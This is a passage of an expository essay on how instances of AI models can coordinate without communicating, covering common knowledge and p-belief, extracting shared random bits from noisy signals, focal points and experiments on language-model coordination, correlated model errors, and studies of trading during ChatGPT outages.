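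Synchronized clocks solve this problem. If the message gives the time at which it was sent, both parties know that it must have arrived by one minute after that. Its contents become common knowledge when their clocks reach that time. For example, the US government publishes its monthly jobs figures at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time. If every news feed is sure to carry them within a minute, and all the instances know this, the figures are common knowledge at 8:31 among instances that read those feeds and can see an accurate clock.

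Many contexts show only the date, and a time given at the start of a conversation may be hours old when the instance acts. Halpern and Moses describe a weaker condition, *timestamped common knowledge*, for clocks that don't quite agree. Each party knows the fact when its own clock shows a certain time, knows that the others will know it when their clocks show that time, and so on. This is enough for instances that need to make matching choices but don't have to act at the same moment. Clocks don't help if the news may never arrive, as in the generals' problem.

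### When near-certainty is enough

The generals fail because they refuse to take any risk. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with belief. A player *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least $p$. An event is *evident p-belief* if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. A fact is *common p-belief* if such an event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens. Monderer and Samet proved that if $p$ is close to 1, players can get very close to the equilibria they would have under common knowledge.

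Suppose the payoffs are those of the electronic mail game, but news reports announce the special days, which make up 10% of all days. On a special day, each of two instances independently finds the news with probability 95%. When both have found it, each believes with probability 95% that the other has too, so the news is common 0.95-belief. B is worth choosing if that probability is at least 2/3, so an instance that has read the news chooses B and expects a payoff of $0.95 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.85$. An instance that has found no news chooses A, because the chance that the other has read about a special day is about one in 200.

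The same test explains why the emails failed. Any candidate for the evident event is a group of possible email exchanges on special days. When the shortest exchange in the group occurs, one player can't tell it from an exchange one email shorter, which lies outside the group. That player gives the group a probability below 1/2. The special day is therefore not common p-belief for any $p$ of 1/2 or more, even after 1,000 emails.

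Larger groups need more reliable news. Suppose B pays only if all $n$ instances choose it. An instance that has read the news follows it if

$$(1-\delta)^{n-1} \ge \tfrac{2}{3},$$

where $\delta$ is each instance's chance of missing the news. With $\delta = 0.05$, this works for up to 8 instances, and with $\delta = 0.01$ for up to 41. These figures assume that instances miss the news independently. If they all use one search service, and it either works for everyone or for no one, any instance that has the news can be sure that the others do too.

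Instances must also interpret the news in the same way. In a group of two, if the other instance would classify the day as special only 70% of the time after finding the news, a reader's confidence drops from 95% to $0.95 \times 0.7 = 66.5\%$, just below what B requires. Copies that read the same article will often interpret it alike, but one may have read the article while another read a summary.

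In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had language models play a game of this kind as investors who can withdraw money from a mutual fund early. Withdrawing becomes more attractive as more investors do it and less attractive as the fund's assets get stronger. If the assets are very weak, everyone should withdraw, and if they are very strong, nobody should. In between, as with the two depositors, both outcomes are equilibria.

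When all the investors could see exactly how strong the assets were, the models playing them behaved as the theory predicts if the assets were very strong or very weak. In the middle range, models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. They all had the relevant facts but no convention for choosing between the equilibria.

The models coordinated better when each saw a slightly different, noisy estimate of the assets' strength. Economists predicted this in the theory of *global games*, because a little private noise can leave only one equilibrium, in which investors withdraw if their estimate falls below a cutoff. The models formed similar beliefs about one another and acted close to that cutoff. Anand and colleagues inferred these beliefs from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their choices, but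 the choices also became more consistent.

### Agreeing on noisy signals

A signal that two instances receive imperfectly may still give them a lot of shared information. *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources* (Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) studies how much of such information two parties can use to make the same random choice. Alice reads a long string of fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones. Bob reads a copy in which each bit has independently flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. Without communicating, each must produce $k$ bits, with every possible result equally likely, and they succeed only if all $k$ bits match.

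They could both copy the first $k$ bits they see, which works with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Bogdanov and Mossel proved that no method can succeed with probability above

$$2^{-k\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Bits needed | Copying succeeds | No method exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% |
| 10 | 35% | 46% |
| 20 | 12% | 21% |

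For a single bit, copying is known to be the best method, so the true limit is 90%.

The proof considers one possible output at a time, such as ten zeros. Since all outputs are equally likely, Alice produces this one for a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all strings. A result called the *hypercontractive inequality* limits how well any small set of strings can withstand noise. If a set contains a fraction $\mu$ of all strings, the probability that Alice's string and Bob's noisy copy both fall in it is at most $\mu^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$. Adding this up over the $2^k$ outputs gives

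$$2^k \cdot \left(2^{-k}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)} = 2^{-k\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

(An extra step covers the case where Alice and Bob use different rules.)

Some methods beat copying for long outputs. In Bogdanov and Mossel's method, Alice and Bob agree in advance on $2^k$ reference strings, and each gives the number of the one closest to what they have read. At a 10% error rate, this has little practical value because the method's guaranteed success rate overtakes that of copying only at about 260 bits, where either method works about once in a trillion tries.

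News consists of words and numbers, which have many more possible values than bits. Chan, Mossel and Neeman (2018) found in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* that the advantage over copying disappears as the number of possible symbols grows. If Bob's copy replaces each symbol with a random one 10% of the time, and the number of possible symbols is very large, other methods can hardly beat a success rate of $0.9^k$.

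Bogdanov and Mossel cite earlier work on many parties who each receive their own noisy copy of a string and need to agree on a single bit. It showed that large groups do better if everyone reports whether their copy has more ones or more zeros than if everyone copies the first bit. A clear majority in the original usually survives the noise in every copy. Similarly, a large group of instances would do better to act on the general direction of many news reports than on one detail.

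### Why an exact match is different

More careful processing can't remove the remaining errors. Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1975 that Alice and Bob can't be certain of agreeing on even one random bit, however many noisy bits they read (recounted in Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, 2018).

If Alice's output is random, she must answer 0 for some strings and 1 for others. Noise can turn any string into any other of the same length, so whatever Bob has read, Alice may have read a string that makes her answer 0 or one that makes her answer 1, and whichever answer Bob gives will sometimes differ from hers. Rounding fails for the same reason. If two instances agree to act only on whether a candidate's vote share is above 50%, one may still estimate it at 49.9% and the other at 50.1%.

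Péter Gács and János Körner had asked in 1973 how much randomness two parties can extract if they must always agree. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give the definition. If Alice sees $X$ and Bob sees $Y$, their *common information* is

$$\sup_{f,g} H(f(X)) \quad\text{such that } f(X) = g(Y) \text{ with probability 1},$$

where $H$ is entropy, which measures randomness in bits. For noisy coin tosses it is zero, because only constant functions always agree. Allowing a tiny chance of failure doesn't help much. Bogdanov and Mossel explain that unless Alice and Bob have some randomness exactly in common, they can't extract a number of bits proportional to the length of their strings while their chance of failure shrinks to zero.

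The limit does not apply to a date string, because both parties receive exactly the same characters. Suppose Alice's and Bob's contexts contain the same date but different noisy accounts of the news. Both can ignore the news and output the date, so they always agree. A uniformly chosen day of the year has about 8.5 bits of entropy, all of which counts as common information however noisy the rest of the contexts are.

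Unlike the date, the last digits of an official figure, such as the closing value of a share index, are unknown in advance, but everyone who looks them up afterwards finds the same ones. The instances still need a convention for which index to use and how many decimal places to keep.

These limits matter only if the instances need their shared choice to be random. If they do, a few messages would not be enough to correct the errors in a long noisy signal. Canonne and colleagues show that the communication needed to agree reliably on $k$ bits grows in proportion to $k$.

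### Reacting to news and coordinating on it

Investors may sell after a bad jobs report because they think shares are worth less, because they expect everyone else to sell, or both. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin separated these motives in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each investor wants to choose an action close to both the true state of the economy and the actions of other investors. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, is the weight each investor places on matching the others.

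Each investor sees a public signal with precision $\alpha$ and a private signal with precision $\beta$, where higher precision means less noise. In equilibrium, the weight that each investor's action gives to the public signal is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta(1-r)}.$$

An investor who cares only about the economy has $r = 0$. If the two signals are equally precise, this investor gives each a weight of 1/2. At $r = 1/2$, the weight on the public signal rises to 2/3, and at $r = 0.9$ it rises to 91%. The weight rises because the public signal also helps investors predict one another, even though it is no more accurate than before.

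An experiment based on the model would give one instance the public signal and tell it that the others have only their private signals. The public signal then no longer helps the instance predict the others' errors, so the weight it puts on that signal should fall back to $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, whatever $r$ is. If the weight doesn't change, the instance was reacting only to the information in the signal. A sunspot offers a cleaner test, because an instance has no reason to react to an irrelevant event unless it expects others to react.

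### Evidence from markets

Researchers can't run this experiment on real markets, but they can compare trading during AI service outages with trading at other times. If traders act alike because they use the same AI system, they should act less alike while it is down.

Cao, Wang and Yang used this idea to study cryptocurrency markets in *When AI Fails* (2026). Ballestero and colleagues cite the paper as field evidence that access to generative AI leads to algorithmic monoculture. In *AIDA* (2026), Wu lists it among several outage studies that relied on only one or two AI providers.

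*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) applied the method to US stocks. It covers 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Trading volume from retail investors, people who trade for themselves, fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to make trading decisions.

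Prices also moved together less during outages. Across the whole market, a single common factor explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages. Within industries, the figures were 20.8% and 14.1%. Volatility specific to individual firms fell by 12.1% during outages, while market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%.

These results fit the view that ChatGPT makes investors act more alike, but they don't identify how, because He had no access to the questions that investors asked, the answers they received or the trades in individual accounts. The measures of disagreement between investors are also indirect, since they come from trading volume. The fall in retail trading remained when He left out days with news about the firm, inflation figures or a meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, so major public announcements can't fully explain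 investors' use of ChatGPT.

The study also doesn't show that anyone used news to coordinate. A retail investor who asks whether to sell gets an answer from one instance, which has no information about the answers other instances give other investors. If the answers are similar, investors will sell together without anyone planning it, as in Ezaki's groups with a shared identifier.

Acting alike can mean sharing good information or sharing mistakes. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models both effects. In its model, as more traders use language models, their orders contain more information, but their errors also become more correlated. Market efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls. The paper also uses data from ChatGPT outages, which suggest that prices took longer to absorb information when the service was down.

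He's study found signs of shared mistakes. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by retail investors tended to precede a short fall in prices and then a recovery, as one would expect from overreaction. However, most of these estimates were only weakly significant. The pattern was also weaker for firms with more recent news. He's explanation is that ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more information to draw on. If so, a busy news day could make instances less alike, even though more of them have something to react to.

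Some trading bots don't consult a language model when news arrives. Wu compared AI outages with bot trading on the Ethereum blockchain between January 2025 and October 12, 2026. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to about 67% of its usual level, but the bots already running kept trading as before. These bots compete to submit trades within milliseconds, while a request to a language model takes seconds. If they respond alike to a public event, the likely cause is a common rule in similar code that AI systems helped write beforehand.

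*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with one asset, in which the researchers knew the asset's true value and chose when new information arrived. Two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Models therefore do not need identical weights to react alike, and many different models in a market could still respond to news in much the same way.

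That matters most when investors also have a reason to follow one another, as in a bank run. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which AI systems that process information well, rely on common data and act fast make crises quicker and more severe. Investors in the model react both to the news and to how they expect others to react, and these two motives reinforce each other.

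## Shared training data and obvious choices

Two instances that share no news or random draw can still meet if both go to the most obvious place. Game theorists call such a place a *focal point*, an option that stands out to all players, so that each expects the others to pick it. People learn from their shared culture which options are obvious, and instances of a model learn this in training. Models from different companies learn much of it from the same text.

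### Schelling's games

Schelling (1980) developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, by trying out puzzles on people he knew. The most famous puzzle is how to meet a stranger in New York tomorrow when you can't arrange a time or place. Many of his students chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association.

Focal points also worked when the players' interests differed. In one game, two players choose heads or tails and win money only if they match. Heads pays $3 to the first player and $2 to the second, and tails does the reverse. Schelling put 22 people in each position, and 16 of the first players and 15 of the second chose heads. A random pair would therefore have matched 58% of the time, whereas no pair would have matched if everyone had chosen the side that paid them more.

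An option is a better focal point if it is the only one of its kind. When pairs of commanders had to draw the same boundary on a map without communicating, most followed the river. A road would have been just as practical, but there were several roads and only one river.

Too much information can hide a focal point. Schelling asked pairs of people, one with an income of $100 and the other with $150, to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an even split.

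Schelling also imagined a sign on the wall telling all the players to choose the letter R if in doubt. The sign would be a public signal that never changes, so it could help players settle on one Nash equilibrium but not alternate between several. In the heads-or-tails game, the first player gets the larger prize whenever both choose heads. If a coin toss decided between heads and tails, each player would get $2.50 on average. Training can't replace the coin because, like the sign, it favours the same answer every time.

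### Three ways to stand out

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied why people succeed in such games. Their work distinguishes three ways in which an answer can stand out:

- *Primary salience*: it is the first answer that comes to mind.
- *Secondary salience*: a player expects it to be the first answer that comes to the other player's mind.
- *Schelling salience*: it stands out as a unique solution to the problem of matching, whether or not anyone thinks of it first.

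In an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, language models named different positive numbers depending on whether they had to match a partner. When any number would do, 37% of their answers were 7 and only 6% were 1. When they had to match, 79% were 1. The number 1 stands out as the smallest positive whole number, whereas 7 is one of many lucky or popular numbers.

### Sixteen models and 301 people

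That question was one of 12 in the experiment. Others asked for things such as a city, a colour or a month. Each question had three versions. In one, subjects could give any valid answer. In another, they earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the third, for giving a different answer.

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models every version of every question 50 times and collected 28,800 responses in November 2025. Six models were closed: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other ten had downloadable weights and came from the DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and Qwen3 series. The experiment also included 301 people in the United States, who took part on November 24, 2025. Each person saw only one version of the questions and could earn a $1 bonus.

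The table gives the average agreement rates:

| | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Instances of two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Even different models with no reason to match gave the same answer more often than people who were trying to match. But people were much better at giving different answers.

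The models varied widely in how they responded to the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly, with agreement rates of 61%, 85% and 12% in the three versions. Gemma 3 27B barely responded, with rates of 92%, 92% and 93%. Claude Sonnet 4's answers agreed 89% of the time when any answer would do, but only 79% when matching was rewarded.

Trying to match can backfire if there is more than one good focal point. When the models had to match on a letter of the alphabet, 50% of their answers were E, the most common letter in English, and 46% were A, the first letter. Two of these answers drawn at random would match about 47% of the time. People did better on this question, matching about 54% of the time, because 73% of them chose A.

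An unusual answer can also be an obvious choice. When the models had to differ, 33% of their letters were Q, up from 10% when any letter would do, and 30% of their months were September. No more than about 7% of people chose any one letter. The models' written reasoning often included a plan to pick something obscure, which fails if the partner has the same idea of what is obscure.

The prompts for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly, but the prompt for any valid answer did not, so some of the change from 58% may come from the extra thinking. The first two prompts differ from each other by only a few words, so the gap between 72% and 27% is better evidence that the reward itself changed the models' choices.

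### How much identical weights add

Two instances of one model agreed more often than instances of two different models, by 21 percentage points when any answer would do, 19 when the task rewarded matching and 18 when it rewarded differing. As a rough estimate, identical weights add about 20 points to the agreement that comes from similar training. Different models agreed more often than people did, by 23, 22 and 5 points in the same three conditions.

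The gap between copies and different models doesn't show that copies do anything special when they meet. Let $p_i(k)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $k$. Two instances of model $i$ agree with probability $\sum_k p_i(k)^2$, and an instance of model $i$ agrees with one of model $j$ with probability $\sum_k p_i(k)\,p_j(k)$. The average of the two models' agreement with themselves, minus their agreement with each other, is

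$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_i(k)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_j(k)^2 - \sum_k p_i(k)\,p_j(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl(p_i(k) - p_j(k)\bigr)^2.$$

This can't be negative. It measures how different the two models' answering habits are, and it would be just as large if no instance ever thought about its partner.

The comparison is also an imperfect way to separate the effect of weights from that of training. Some of the "different" models are closely related. For example, DeepSeek made its three smaller models by further training Llama and Qwen models. Such pairs agree more than unrelated models would, which makes the gap look smaller. But the models also differ in size, default temperature and the training that each company adds at the end, so identical weights don't account for the whole gap. A cleaner experiment would train one model twice on the same data from different random starting points.

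Two people are more like two different models than two copies of the same model. There is no human figure comparable to the one for copies, because a person asked the same question 50 times would remember being asked before.

### Temperature and knowledge of the copy

Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at each model's lowest and highest allowed temperatures. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three versions, which helped instances match but made it harder for them to differ. The highest setting lowered agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount. Even then, people were better at differing and models at matching.

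The models had other answers available. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for letters and months) and then choose one at random, two instances of the same model agreed 12% of the time. That is less than half the rate when they were simply trying to differ, but still well above the roughly 2% that truly random choices from the same lists would give.

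Telling the models that the partner was using "an identical copy of you" made little difference on average. Agreement rose by 1.7 points when the models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 points when they were rewarded for differing, and neither change was statistically significant. The models did seem to use the information, since they wrote about 36% more reasoning and mentioned randomizing more often when they had to differ from a copy. Only the models that don't reason at length before answering became clearly better at differing.

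One would expect this result if copies match mainly because they share a rule. It is weaker evidence against the idea that instances treat their own choices as evidence about a copy's choices, because the original prompts already identified each model's partner as another language model, which may have been enough for the model to expect similar reasoning.

### When the obvious choice depends on culture

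Multiple-choice questions can be harder than open ones, because the answer a model would otherwise give may not be on the list. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions, running each one 90 times with three random orders of the options. Bardsley and colleagues had earlier given the same questions to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

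Their score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people, for three Llama models with 70 billion parameters (versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3) and for two Qwen models with 72 billion (versions 2 and 2.5):

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, any answer | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
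| Amsterdam, matching pays | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, any answer | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, matching pays | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that models do at least as well as people in Amsterdam, but that people do clearly better in Nottingham when trying to match. The Nottingham conclusion fits their results for a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. It fits the table less well, since Llama is ahead of people in Nottingham and Qwen is only just behind.

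The models' failures on particular questions are clearer. Three of the Nottingham questions gave them the most trouble:

- **A time of the week.** People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night over options such as Monday morning. The models split between two answers.
- **A place.** The options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first.
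- **A prize.** People chose to win money and scored 4.33. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

When a prompt placed both players in Nottingham and asked for a choice that would suit someone from there, nearly all the models chose Saturday night on the first question, which raised their score to 4.74. The prompt didn't help with the second question. A different prompt, which asked for the option least like the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88.

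The models now matched one another on Ontario, while people matched on Florida, so a person paired with a model would still have failed to match. Copies can coordinate as long as they all find the same thing obvious, even if they don't know what people find obvious. Culture matters when the partner is a person or a model with different habits.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not reliably improve their scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then defaulted to the first option in the list. Choosing the first option fails when the order changes between runs, although it would work for copies that read exactly the same text.

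With longer reasoning, models can also find too many clues. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. The year 2000 is an easy choice, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. With the Nottingham prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. There is a good reason for each choice, but players match only if they settle on the same reason. The extra details in Schelling's tax puzzle caused a similar problem.

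The test of reasoning effort covered only these two models, but Ballestero and colleagues similarly found that models that reason before answering were about as good at matching as those that don't, and better at differing.

A focal point can help players match each other's choices, and if the players have different roles, it can also help them divide things. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players each have a position on a board scattered with discs of different values. Each player secretly assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player.

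GPT-oss-120B played against the recorded choices of university students. Together they earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students and 66 when the program always followed the nearest-player rule. The players' positions served as roles, and the idea that nearby things belong to a player gave them a convention. The model was paired with people, so the result doesn't show how two copies of it would do.

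### Similar beliefs

Training also gives instances similar beliefs, so they come close to having the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires. Unlike any two people, two instances have exactly the same information before they read their contexts, because everything they know at that point comes from the same weights.

The Bach lover and the Stravinsky lover, for example, disagreed about which team would win tonight's match. Two copies of a model would give the teams roughly the same odds, so they would agree on how fair it was to choose the concert by the result of the match.

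Shared training data gives copies of a model only an approximation to a common prior. An instance's estimate can change with the wording of a question or with random sampling. The prior must also cover what the other players are likely to know, and training may provide little information about that.

Different models also give many of the same answers, including wrong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

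On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with separate training would probably exceed the chance rate.

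More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 points more often than other pairs. Agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Choosing a model from another company may therefore reduce the correlation between errors less than one would hope.

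A common prior can include false beliefs, because Aumann's theorem requires the players to have the same probabilities, not accurate ones. If two instances mistakenly believe that the same station is the biggest in a city, they can still meet there.

Evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and lists overlapping training data as one possible cause. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Because both models' errors subtract the same outcome, they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters chose their probabilities uniformly at random, the correlation between their errors would be

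$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75.$$

The correlations alone are therefore weak evidence of shared beliefs. The measure that Kim and colleagues used doesn't have this problem.

### Options without shared labels

Heads can be a focal point only if both players call the same side heads. Suppose two players each see a plain disc with a red side and a blue side, but the colours may be swapped for one of them. They cannot tell whether their choices will match if both choose red.

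Ballestero and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a strategy *neutral* if it doesn't depend on the options' labels, and a set of strategies *anonymous* if it doesn't depend on which player is which. If swapping the labels of two options leaves a strategy unchanged, the two must have the same probability. With $n$ options that differ only in their labels, a neutral player therefore chooses each with probability $1/n$, and two such players match with probability

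$$n \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Without labels on the options, two players find it much easier to differ than to match. With ten options, they match 10% of the time and differ 90% of the time. Each player can guarantee these rates whatever the other does, and no strategy guarantees a higher rate of either.

Players can do better if the options differ in some way that both can see. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, the best they can expect is 0.1 points. If one lever is worth only 0.9, both should pull it, because it is the only one of its kind. If they aimed for one of the other nine, they would match once in nine tries and expect about 0.11 points.

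Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called *other-play*. In ordinary self-play, an AI system learns by playing with itself, so both players can come to rely on an arbitrary habit such as pulling the third lever. In other-play, the system trains with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' strategies, $J$ their expected score, and $\phi$ a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. The method looks for the strategies that maximize

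$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr).$$

Always pulling the third lever scores badly here because relabelling can turn that lever into any of the nine equal levers. No relabelling can turn the 0.9 lever into another one, so pulling it keeps its full score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes an equivalent setup in which each player independently picks a random relabelling at the start and then follows the strategy under those labels.

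In the lever experiment, agents trained by self-play scored 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by other-play scored 0.9 with both.

Instances of one language model share arbitrary habits, as partners from a single training run do. If both see the same ten numbered levers, they may both pull number 1 and score the full point. If each sees the levers numbered in a different order, that habit is useless, and they should pull the one lever that pays 0.9 instead of 1. This would be the better choice even if that lever paid only 0.12, because picking randomly among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average.
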